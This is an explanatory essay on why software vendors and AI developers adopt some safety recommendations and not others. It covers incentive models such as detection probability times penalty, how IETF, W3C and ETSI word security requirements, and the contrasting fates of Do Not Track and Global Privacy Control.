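# Which safety recommendations AI developers adopt, and how guidance is written to be implemented

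## What adoption means, and why developers follow some advice and not other advice

Safety recommendations in computing advise software vendors and artificial intelligence (AI) developers on how to keep their products from causing harm. They range from a request to fix one flaw in a program to proposals for how a company should decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Standards bodies, governments, academic researchers and outside reviewers issue them, mostly without the power to enforce them. Developers adopt some recommendations quickly and ignore others for years. They also say they follow some that nobody outside the company can check.

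Software vendors have received such advice for decades and AI developers for only a few years, so most of the theory comes from software. Around 2000, economists and computer scientists began to ask why vendors leave out protections they know how to build. They attributed this more to incentives than to technique.

### Recommendations, standards, commitments and laws

A recommendation is advice on what a developer should do, from someone who cannot force the developer to follow it. A developer that ignores one breaks no rule, though it may face criticism.

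A standard is a more formal document. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body adopts for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also reserves the word "standard" for voluntary documents and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations", according to the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022). Many standards contain the word MUST, but it binds only companies that want to claim conformity.

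Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), by the campaign group ECOS, points to the James Elliott case, in which the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards, which European bodies write to support EU legislation, form part of EU law. Customers can also make a standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

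A commitment is a developer's public promise to do something, often made at a government's request. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty in itself, so the developer mainly risks its reputation. A law comes from a legislature, or from a regulator using powers the legislature gave it, and a company that breaks a law can face fines, court orders or exclusion from a market.

### What an adoption rate counts

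Adoption means that the developer does what is recommended. Published adoption rates often use a looser definition. A rate may count companies that signed a document, say they comply, publish evidence of compliance, or were checked by an outsider who found the measure in place. This outside check is called verification, and without it the accurate term is "claimed adoption."

These counts can differ widely even for a single company. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, signed contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to implement every control in a cybersecurity standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the US Justice Department's press release *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025), the company scored its own implementation at 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. For the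 three years before that, it had no consolidated written plan describing how its systems met the requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. Only about 22% of the controls were in place, according to the law firm Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025). MORSECORP corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

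A count of signatures or self-reports would have listed MORSECORP as an adopter throughout. One case that the government caught is weak evidence of how common such gaps between claims and practice are. But MORSECORP overstated its score even though a false claim carried legal liability, and a developer that overstates how well it keeps a voluntary commitment usually faces less liability.

### Costs that fall on other people

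An externality is a harm or benefit to others from someone's choice. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that poor security results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He argued that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

His opening example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The banks used much the same technology under different liability rules, though other differences between the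 countries may also have contributed.

Anderson took a second example from the economist Hal Varian. Around 2000, attackers were taking over large numbers of home computers and using them to flood websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer's owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Vendors also have reasons to put off security. In a market where the early leader tends to win everything, a company gains by shipping first and repairing later, and strict security controls make work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract customers to a platform. Anderson concluded that a vendor who ships an insecure first version is often behaving rationally.

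The same reasoning predicts which protections will spread. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review article by Anderson and Moore, compared insecure machines on the internet to air pollution. It also reported that networks were slow to adopt more secure versions of the internet's systems for looking up addresses and routing traffic, because such protections may be worth little to their first users until many others have them too. SSH, which encrypts remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, had already spread widely. A company that installed either one benefited internally right away, whatever other companies did.

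### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

If customers paid more for safe products, vendors would have a reason to make them even without advice. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this incentive can fail when buyers can't judge quality. In its example, used-car sellers know whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers then offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

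In Akerlof's formal version, car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their car at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody trades.

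Anderson and Moore apply this to software. A vendor can claim that its product is secure, but buyers have no good reason to believe it and so will not pay extra, which leaves the vendor little reason to spend money on making the product secure. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 post on the blog Financial Cryptography, raises the fair objection that Akerlof's model needs a seller who knows the quality, while sellers of security know as little as their customers. Anderson and Moore partly concede this, writing that in many cases vendors do not know how secure their own software is. This matters in practice because requiring vendors to disclose how secure their software is may be enough if they know, but otherwise someone has to measure it first.

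Akerlof listed institutions that help buyers, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee helps because it moves the risk to the seller. Certificates are more doubtful, and their value depends heavily on who pays for them. Under the Orange Book, the US government's older scheme for evaluating secure products, the government ran the evaluations and relied on the results. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, and Anderson argued that vendors therefore look for the most lenient one. He based this partly on half a dozen disputed cases he had worked on, all of them evaluations that had already gone wrong. Anderson and Moore report better evidence from a study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that about 3% of websites were malicious, but about 8% of those with a certificate from one large vendor were, because dubious sites had more use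 for the certificate.

### A rule for predicting adoption

The economist Gary Becker supplied the other piece. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit, allowing for the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment, exceeds what the person could get by spending the time and resources elsewhere. A developer's choice to skip a safety measure fits the same frame. Take a measure that the developer is able to carry out. If money is all that counts and the developer is indifferent to risk, it adopts the measure when

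B + p × F > C

where B is the measure's benefit to the developer itself, C is its cost, p is the chance that someone detects its absence, and F is what the developer loses in that event. F can be a fine, but for voluntary advice it is more often a lost contract or a run of bad publicity. Society has a different test. It gains from the measure when B + E > C, where E is the benefit to everyone else. E appears nowhere in the developer's sum, which is the externality problem in one line.

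In this invented example, a company sells home internet routers. Automatic security updates would cost it $2 million and save it $0.5 million in support calls. They would also prevent $5 million in damage to other people from hijacked routers, so society would be $3.5 million better off with the updates. If an outsider reveals that the routers lack automatic updates, the company loses contracts worth $4 million in profit.

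| In millions of dollars (invented) | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the vendor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of detection × penalty | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Total reason to adopt | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Cost to the vendor | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vendor's choice | declines | adopts |

The vendor adopts once the chance of detection passes 37.5%. A larger penalty would also work, since at a 10% chance of detection the vendor adopts if exposure would cost it more than $15 million. The rule multiplies the chance of detection by the cost of exposure, so neither gives the vendor a reason to adopt if the other is zero, as when nobody can check or nobody minds what a check finds. In this example, extra checking is worth paying for only if it costs less than the $3.5 million gain.

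Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters crime more than the severity of the sentence. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Those indifferent to risk respond equally to both, and those who dislike it respond more to severity. The studies he cites covered felonies, so they don't show how companies respond. Still, people who issue recommendations rarely control the penalty, but they can sometimes raise the chance of detection.

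Coordinated disclosure gives vendors a clear incentive to fix flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, and they agree on a deadline after which the researcher will publish it. The vendor then knows that its customers will hear about the flaw whether or not a fix is ready. Anderson and Moore cite work by Ashish Arora and colleagues which found that public disclosure made vendors issue fixes faster. Attacks also increased, though reported vulnerabilities declined over time. Financial rewards can also help detect violations. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers. The Justice Department said the whistleblower's share of the MORSECORP settlement was $851,000.

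The rule assumes that a company makes decisions as one careful person would, which no company does. Anderson and Moore suggest that staff at the British banks knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became lazy, which is different from deciding to accept more fraud. The rule is best read as a prediction of what developers will tend to do.

### Two traps in reading adoption rates

A high adoption rate may not mean that the advice succeeded. Scholars of international law once treated high compliance as a sign that treaties worked. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others found that states mostly comply with their treaties, and that lapses come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or events beyond a state's control. They inferred that enforcement has little to do with compliance. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed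 that states mostly comply but rejected the inference about enforcement.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

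This selection problem also affects recommendations, especially those that developers help write. Easy advice scores high because it takes little effort to follow. Downs and colleagues also modeled two states that cut tariffs, and in their model deeper cuts make cheating more tempting. A cut of 5% holds if each state punishes a violation for two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The adoption rule similarly implies that developers need a larger private benefit or a larger expected penalty to adopt a costlier measure.

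Adoption rates can also mislead because they don't show what developers would have done without the advice. Suppose a committee publishes ten measures and every developer already takes eight of them. Adoption is 80% on the day of publication, but the committee has changed nothing. Advice that only a fifth of developers follow may have achieved far more if those developers would not otherwise have acted. Downs and colleagues similarly measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating that baseline from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand, and admit that either estimate is crude. On this view, shallow agreements can still have value, but they are poor evidence that more demanding ones would work without enforcement.

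### Feasibility, incentive and verification

Three questions make adoption rates easier to interpret. The first is feasibility, meaning whether the developer has the techniques, time and money to carry out the measure. A large company may be able to adopt a measure that a volunteer project cannot, and some advice requires techniques that nobody has yet. Vague advice is also infeasible, because a developer cannot carry out an instruction whose meaning it has to guess.

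A developer has an incentive to adopt a safety practice if the benefit to itself, plus the likely penalty for being caught without it, outweighs the burden of adopting it. It helps to consider this incentive as it stood before the advice appeared, since a developer with a strong reason to act may have started already.

A recommendation is verifiable if an outsider can tell whether the developer has followed it. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a policy, but checking whether its staff follow the policy usually requires access that only the company can grant.

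## How internet and European standards bodies write security requirements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange email, web pages and other traffic. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. Neither organisation can make a company use its standards. Harald Alvestrand, then chair of the IETF, wrote in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (2004) that it does not try to mandate its standards or police their use.

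Companies follow many of these standards anyway, because their products have to work with everyone else's. This pressure is weaker for security requirements, since a product can often leave out a protection and still connect. Whether companies adopt a security requirement therefore depends more on how it is worded.

### Engineers as authors

Many of the people who write these standards are engineers at companies that will later implement them. Anyone can join an IETF working group's mailing list for free, and participants formally speak for themselves, not their employers. W3C working groups consist mostly of staff from member organisations, plus some invited experts. Browser makers have particular influence there because people can use a new web feature only if their browser supports it.

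IETF groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Pete Resnick (2014) explained that a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. He argued that five people in favour and a hundred against could still amount to rough consensus if the hundred had no unanswered technical point. In principle, this prevents a company from winning a decision by sending more engineers.

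Both bodies also test whether independent teams can build working products from the text. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires at least two independent, interoperating implementations and widespread use before an IETF specification becomes a full Internet Standard. But a specification can enter the earlier stage, Proposed Standard, without any implementation, and many widely used protocols have stayed there. W3C groups must show adequate implementation experience before a specification becomes a Recommendation, W3C's finished standard. They commonly aim for two independent implementations of every feature and can drop a feature that nobody implements.

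### Requirement words

Scott Bradner's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (1997) defines words that indicate how binding an instruction is for implementers. RFCs (Requests for Comments) are the documents in which the IETF publishes its standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for valid reasons, but the implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional. Barry Leiba added in 2017 that the words carry these meanings only in capitals.

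Bradner told authors to use such words "with care and sparingly", only for behaviour that systems need in order to work together or for limits on behaviour that could cause harm. Authors should not use them to impose a favourite method where another would work as well.

A MUST about message format needs little outside enforcement, because a vendor that gets the format wrong soon finds that its product can't communicate with anyone else's. In terms of the adoption rule, the chance of detection is close to 1 and the penalty is a product that doesn't work.

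A program can often ignore a security requirement and still appear to work. Suppose an email program MUST check a server's certificate, the digital credential that proves the server's identity. A program that skips the check still connects, and may connect more often because it accepts servers with expired or faulty certificates. Bradner warned that the effects of ignoring a security requirement can be subtle, and he asked authors to explain them because most implementers would not have taken part in the discussion behind the text.

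### Threats, exclusions and remaining risks

Every RFC has to include a section on security. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, wrote that these sections had historically been "relatively weak", and set out what a good one contains. It starts from a threat model, a description of what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. For the internet, they assumed that an attacker has nearly complete control of the network between two computers, and can read, alter, delete or forge any message between them, but has not taken over either computer.

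A protocol that sends a reusable password unencrypted is insecure even against an attacker who can only listen, because the attacker can copy the password and log in later. Under the same model, authors may leave out attacks by someone who controls one of the two communicating computers. Rescorla and Korver considered such attacks extraordinarily hard to stop, but noted that good design can limit the damage.

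Protocol authors must say which attacks they exclude and why. For the rest, they must say which attacks the protocol protects against and which it is vulnerable to. They should also describe the risk that remains after the protections are in place, for example from a faulty implementation. They don't have to make the protocol immune to every attack.

A group can therefore meet this requirement by disclosing a weakness without fixing it. Groups can do this for almost any protocol, and a reviewer can check before publication whether the security section covers eavesdropping or forged messages. Disclosure helps the companies that choose and deploy the protocol, but does little for people who never see an RFC.

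### Building a protection and using it

Jeffrey Schiller's *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (2002) distinguishes what software must contain from what its users must switch on. It also describes a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, at a time when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that the IETF should standardise the best security available, whatever national policies were.

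Schiller concluded that security should be mandatory to implement but need not be mandatory to use. An organisation running an isolated network might reasonably turn encryption off if it slowed the system down. The software still has to include encryption, so that anyone who needs it can turn it on.

This moves the decision from the vendor to whoever runs the system. The vendor pays to build the feature, and a tester can confirm its presence. But the company running the system may leave the feature off when the people at risk are its customers or strangers, which is the externality problem. The share of products that contain encryption can therefore be far higher than the share of traffic that is encrypted.

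### Partial protection

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of internet surveillance by the United States and its allies. The next year, Farrell and Tschofenig published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which committed the IETF to designing protocols that mitigate mass surveillance "where possible". They wrote that mitigation "does not imply an ability to completely prevent or thwart an attack". A protocol can mitigate surveillance just by making it more expensive or easier to detect. For instance, if mail servers encrypt the messages they exchange, an agency that once copied everything from a cable may have to break into the servers or demand the messages from the provider.

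Farrell and Tschofenig gave no test for "where possible", so each working group decides for itself what is possible. But they expected a group to be able to explain how it had considered surveillance and to justify its design decisions.

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) applies the same thinking to systems that cannot yet support full protection. Older security protocols tended to be all or nothing, so a connection failed if the two computers could not verify each other's identity. Operators who grew tired of failed connections switched the protocol off, which left all their traffic unencrypted.

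Dukhovni proposed that two systems encrypt whenever both can, and verify identities whenever they can. Encryption without verification protects against someone who only listens to the traffic, but not against an attacker who sits between the two systems and impersonates each to the other. Dukhovni therefore required that software not present an unverified connection as equivalent to a verified one, and that the method not override a stricter policy. Unverified encryption is better than none, but it would be a loss if vendors used it as a reason to stop working on verification.

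### Whether the bodies exclude infeasible measures

Neither the IETF nor W3C appears to have a written rule that a specification may contain only feasible mitigations. The closest is the requirement for working implementations, which applies late in the process and never applies to an IETF protocol that remains a Proposed Standard. Limiting specifications to feasible measures is better described as a practice, which is evident in the wording of their guidance.

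Browser fingerprinting lets a website recognise a visitor from a combination of details such as screen size and installed fonts, without storing anything on the visitor's computer. Nick Doty (2019), who edited W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications*, considered it implausible that widely deployed technical measures could eliminate fingerprinting by a determined adversary. The guidance sets smaller goals for specification authors, who can design features that reveal less or make more users look alike.

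The goals also depend on the kind of fingerprinting. Some sites run code that queries the browser for details. Researchers can detect this, so making it detectable is a realistic goal. Other sites use only the information that a browser sends with every request, which can't be detected from outside, so the guidance focuses on limiting that information. Authors should also mark features that contribute to fingerprinting, so that browser makers that care more about privacy than their rivals can restrict them.

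W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a June draft from its Security Interest Group that W3C has not endorsed, takes the same approach to threats in general. Groups may mitigate a threat, transfer it to someone else or accept it, and they should document what remains. The guide acknowledges that a specification "might not be able to address those threats directly" when they arise from how companies build or deploy a feature, but says groups should still record them and who is responsible for them.

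The guide gives the example of a payment feature where a user approves a $10 charge and the merchant later claims the user approved $100. It also asks groups to give exact answers. If a network attacker could alter a request, the group should point to the line that restricts the feature to secure connections, not just write that it has "mitigated" the threat. The guide tells groups to ask who bears the harm when something goes wrong, a direct question about externalities, but nothing requires them to protect those people.

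Feasibility also changes after publication. On W3C's public security mailing list in March 2026, Tom Jones objected to requiring an analysis of threats and mitigations in every standard. He thought the requirement relied on the "demonstrably false" assumption that authors could settle both while writing the specification. He preferred a separate analysis that people could update without changing the standard. Sporny (2026), who runs the software company Digital Bazaar, replied that nobody was claiming authors could do this and that groups can already revise finished specifications in "maintenance mode". He thought a separate document would add so much procedure that nobody would keep it up to date.

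Jones was right that threats change, and Sporny did not dispute this, but they disagreed about where to keep the analysis. The June guide allows both arrangements, with small analyses inside the specification and large ones published separately. Neither arrangement adds revised mitigations to products that companies have already sold.

The IETF has at times required more than implementers would deliver. For years it required every device using IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, to include the encryption system IPsec. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten, 2011) changed this from a requirement (MUST) to a recommendation (SHOULD) to fit practice, explaining that some devices could justify protecting their traffic in other ways.

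### Matching requirements to a product's risk

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is one of three official EU standards organisations. It is writing a standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, to support the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with software. Using the standard is voluntary but offers a legal advantage, because regulators treat a product that follows a harmonised standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026).

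Operating systems run everything from toys to data centres, so one list of requirements would be too strict for some products or too lenient for others. ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for Operating Systems (OS)* (December 2025) divides operating systems into 16 profiles. A manufacturer scores its product from 0 to 2 on factors such as the sensitivity of the data it stores and its exposure to the open internet. Formulas convert the scores into a likelihood and an impact for each threat, and the manufacturer has to apply mitigations until both are low.

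The likelihood of an attack through an undiscovered flaw depends on the highest of five scores. These cover the number of user accounts, how many people use the system at once, the sensitivity of its functions, attackers' physical access to the device, and incoming traffic from untrusted networks. A highest score of 0 means low likelihood, 1 means medium and 2 means high. Using the highest score stops a manufacturer from offsetting one serious exposure with low scores elsewhere.

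| Profile in the December 2025 draft | Highest of the five scores | Likelihood before mitigation | Entries on its full mitigation list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth speaker without an internet connection | 0 | Low | None |
| Internet-enabled power switch | 1 | Medium | 21 |
| Home wireless router | 2 | High | 37, after removing two repeats |

Reducing this likelihood from medium to low requires four mitigations, including an automated check of the source code for memory errors. Reducing it from high to low requires a list of thirteen entries, some of which contain several measures. One entry lets manufacturers choose among extensive testing while the software runs, testing with extreme input values, and writing the software in a programming language that prevents most memory errors. A manufacturer with millions of lines of older code can therefore test the code instead of rewriting all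 of it.

The profiles make the requirements more feasible, but they also give manufacturers a reason to understate risk, because a lower score can remove many obligations. Manufacturers set the scores themselves, based on the product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Authorities can challenge a score by requesting documentation and, if necessary, the source code, but only if they have the staff to review it.

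Standards can also limit a requirement to products that have the necessary hardware. The April 2026 draft of ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* includes a mitigation that places programs at unpredictable locations in memory so that attackers can't easily find them. It applies only if the platform has a memory management unit, the hardware that controls how programs use memory, and the product uses virtual memory. An inspector can check these two conditions much more easily than a condition like "where possible".

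The standard was still a draft in early October 2026. Lithuania's standards body listed ETSI's *prEN 304 626 V1.0.1*, titled *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), for comment from 26 August to 25 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reported that ETSI expected to finish by December the 17 drafts it released in August. Once finished, the standard will give manufacturers the legal advantage only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal. The profile lists may also change, since ETSI warned readers of the earlier December draft to expect substantial revisions.

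### Rewriting a vague requirement

The December draft contains the sentence "The product shall be designed and developed in a secure manner." (ETSI bans the word "must" from its standards and uses "shall".) Any manufacturer could claim to meet that requirement, and an inspector who disagreed would have nothing specific to cite. ETSI made it testable by listing mitigations under it, each with a pass or fail verdict.

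A usable version starts with a particular harm. Memory errors occur when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can exploit them to take control of a device. The next thing to choose is an action that reveals such errors, such as running the product under a tool that detects them. Engineers also need to know when to stop, and the December draft sets that point at 95% of the code. The April draft adds what to do about each error, which is to repair it or to document the remaining risk and any measure that compensates for it. Combining the two drafts gives a requirement like this:

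> Before release, the manufacturer shall run the product under a tool that detects memory errors until the tests have exercised at least 95% of the code. The manufacturer shall repair each error found, or document the remaining risk and any measure that reduces it. It shall keep the coverage log and the error report.

An engineer can estimate the cost of this work, and an inspector can ask for the log. ETSI also rules out unsupported statements that a manufacturer has done something.

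The new version covers much less than the old one. It does nothing about weak passwords, and the missing 5% may include code that runs only when something goes wrong. A line of code can also work correctly in a test and fail when an attacker supplies unusual input. Because documenting a risk counts as compliance, a manufacturer could ship a flaw it knows about if its written justification satisfied the inspector. ETSI compensates for the narrow scope by listing several mitigations together. By April it had removed the "secure manner" sentence from the clause on secure design, leaving the broad duty to the law that the standard supports.

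### Why some protocols succeed

Thaler and Aboba (2008) studied protocol adoption for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF on long-term technical questions. Their paper, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, counts a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and came into wide use. It compares cases including SSH, a remote-login system, and WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi.

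A protocol's early success depended mostly on meeting a real need, with benefits that outweighed its drawbacks, and on letting people adopt it gradually. Freely available specifications and code helped when competing designs offered similar benefits. Good technical design and security did not seem to matter much at the start. WEP and the first version of SSH both spread despite serious flaws.

Multicast, a way of sending one stream of data to many receivers, was hard to adopt gradually, which helps explain why it struggled to spread across networks. It needed support from the operators of the networks in between, who might gain little from providing it. Rival systems copied the data in ordinary application software, so their users could start without waiting for the operators. Consistent with the adoption rule, Thaler and Aboba observed that protocols do better when the people who bear the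 cost of deploying them also benefit.

Security matters more once a protocol becomes popular, because it then attracts more attackers. Thaler and Aboba found that flawed protocols could survive if people were able to extend and repair them, as happened with Wi-Fi encryption and SSH, but tended to fail if they were hard to change.

These cases are weaker evidence than an experiment. They were chosen after it was known which protocols had succeeded, and any protocol that fails can look in hindsight as if it met no real need. Most of the cases also concern whole protocols rather than individual protections within them. A protection that slows a popular protocol might spread along with it, or vendors might leave it out.

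### Whether feasibility tests give implementers a veto

Engineers who write a standard can reject an expensive protection as infeasible if they work for the companies that would pay for it. They can sincerely think that a feature is impractical when the obstacle is that it would delay a product or annoy business customers. In that case the feature is feasible, but the companies lack an incentive to build it. A requirement for working implementations doesn't show which of the two is missing, because either way nobody builds the feature. Do Not Track, a W3C specification for refusing online tracking, raised this problem sharply.

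Such a disagreement arose over the second version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The IETF working group discussed making encryption compulsory but could not reach consensus, so the 2015 standard, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol Version 2 (HTTP/2)*, by Belshe, Peon and Thomson, left it optional. The major browser makers then supported the new version only over encrypted connections, and they had enough users that any website that wanted the new version's speed had to encrypt.

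The IETF has kept a protection that some businesses opposed. In 2016 a group representing banks asked it to keep an old method of agreeing on encryption keys in TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures most web traffic. Banks used the method to inspect traffic on their own networks, but it also let anyone who obtained a server's private key decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. The working group refused, and the 2018 standard left the method out. This does not show that a standards body can overrule implementers, because the companies that build browsers and large web services mostly wanted the method removed and the objections came from other businesses.

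ETSI's drafts became weaker in some respects and stronger in others. The December draft required manufacturers using the vulnerability-scanner mitigation to run up to three freely usable scanners. If the scanners found a flaw, the manufacturer had to show that it was recent enough to fall within the manufacturer's own repair deadlines, or publish an explanation of how it had reduced the risk. The April draft asked only that manufacturers feed the results into their own process for handling flaws and document what they did with each one. This removed the public explanation, which had given outsiders a way to check. There may have been a good technical reason for the change, since scanners raise false alarms. But the April draft also added mathematical proof that code meets its specification to the list of possible mitigations. ETSI also widened the scope from only the security-relevant parts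 of an operating system in the December draft to the whole system in the August version.

The rules for commenting also affect who influences the text. ETSI records comments that don't propose specific wording but does not act on them, which favours companies that can pay people to draft standards. Participation in the formal enquiry is somewhat broader. Help Net Security lists 41 member organisations that can comment, along with four groups that represent consumers, the environment, workers and small businesses.

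The best reply to the veto objection is that a requirement doesn't protect anyone unless vendors implement it. Making IPsec compulsory did not put it in every device, while partial encryption can protect traffic that would otherwise have none. This reply is convincing when the technique doesn't exist or the devices lack the hardware. It is much weaker when vendors could build the protection but would rather not pay for it. Dropping the requirement may then leave society worse off. A standards body without enforcement powers can do little about that, but a government or a large customer can change the vendor's incentives.

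Standards writers can still make it harder for a company to hide its refusal to follow a requirement. Phrases such as "where possible", or "technically feasible" in the EU's AI Act, leave room for a company to present its reluctance as a technical limit. A condition such as "the platform has a memory management unit" leaves much less room, because anyone with the device can check it.

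## Two web specifications with opposite results: Do Not Track and Certificate Transparency

Do Not Track let people ask websites not to follow them across sites. Certificate Transparency creates public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. Engineers knew how to build both. Most websites ignored Do Not Track, and the W3C gave up on it in 2019. In contrast, almost every certificate that a browser accepts today is in a public log.

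Firefox 135, released on 4 February 2025, removed the Do Not Track checkbox and began enforcing Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates that lacked proof of logging (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2025).

### A one-line request

When a person switched on Do Not Track, their browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent. A 0 meant the person allowed tracking, and if the line was missing, they had stated no preference. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the main alternative around 2010 was a separate opt-out cookie for each advertising network, and people lost these whenever they cleared their cookies. In 2011, Firefox became the first browser to support the signal, SC Media reported.

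W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defined the signal's format, and its *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) set out how websites should respond. The site a person meant to visit could still collect data about the visit and use it to choose its own advertisements, but it could not share the data with outside companies that tracked people. Without the person's consent, advertising networks with content on the page could not link the visit to the person's activity elsewhere or give the browser a unique identifier. The compliance specification made exceptions for billing, security, repairing faults and limiting how often someone saw the same advertisement.

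An advertising network could comply by reading one line in the browser's request and not setting an identifying cookie. But advertisers generally pay more to reach people whose interests they know, so a network that complied while its rivals did not would lose income, while the privacy benefit went to its visitors. The W3C group acknowledged that some companies might depend on tracking and be "unwilling or unable to turn that off".

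Users couldn't tell whether a site had obeyed the signal. The group defined replies that a site could send, such as N for no tracking and D for disregarding the signal. A site that claimed to follow the rules but disregarded a request had to explain why in its privacy policy. But each reply was only the site's own claim. A browser can detect a new cookie, but not whether a company has recorded the visitor's network address on its own computers and later matched it with visits to other sites. In the adoption rule's terms, complying brought a site almost no benefit and cost it advertising income, while violations were hard to detect and carried little penalty.

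Browser makers also had to leave the signal off until the user chose it, so that it expressed a deliberate preference. This made the request harder to dismiss as the browser maker's own wish, but it also meant that fewer people sent it.

### Why W3C stopped

W3C closed the working group on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019), announcing the decision for W3C, wrote that "adoption has not proceeded". According to the final specification, the group closed because there was too little deployment and no sign of planned support from browser makers, advertising companies or others.

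While the group was drafting that explanation, its chair circulated a version that blamed the small number of W3C members willing to implement the standard. Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, suggested that the sites had been unwilling. Browser makers had built the signal, which took them little work, but websites had to act on it. A test of working software can therefore succeed for the part of a specification that is easy to build and reveal little about the rest.

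### A similar signal with a law behind it

In 2020 the privacy researchers Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, working with browser makers, newspapers and campaign groups, proposed a successor to Do Not Track called Global Privacy Control. It also adds one line to each web request, "Sec-GPC: 1", but asks only that the site not sell or share the visitor's data. The California Consumer Privacy Act makes the signal binding on businesses with annual revenue of at least $25 million and on some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also require businesses to respect it, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025).

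People seem to want such a control. In a survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, a 2023 paper by Zimmeck and colleagues, 94% of participants said they would turn it on. The survey measured stated intentions, and one of the signal's designers reported it, but the result suggests that low user demand was not the main obstacle.

Californian officials have begun to penalise companies over opt-outs. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022, according to *Disney to Pay $2.75M for Failed Consumer Opt-Out via Global Privacy Control* (2026), a blog post by UniConsent, which sells consent software. On 9 September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that ignored the Global Privacy Control signal, Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) reported. In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, a record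 under the Act according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* (2026). The state alleged that Disney did not apply customers' opt-outs, including those made through Global Privacy Control, to all the services and devices linked to their accounts, according to the law firm Coblentz (2026). Penalties in California exceeded $4.22 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

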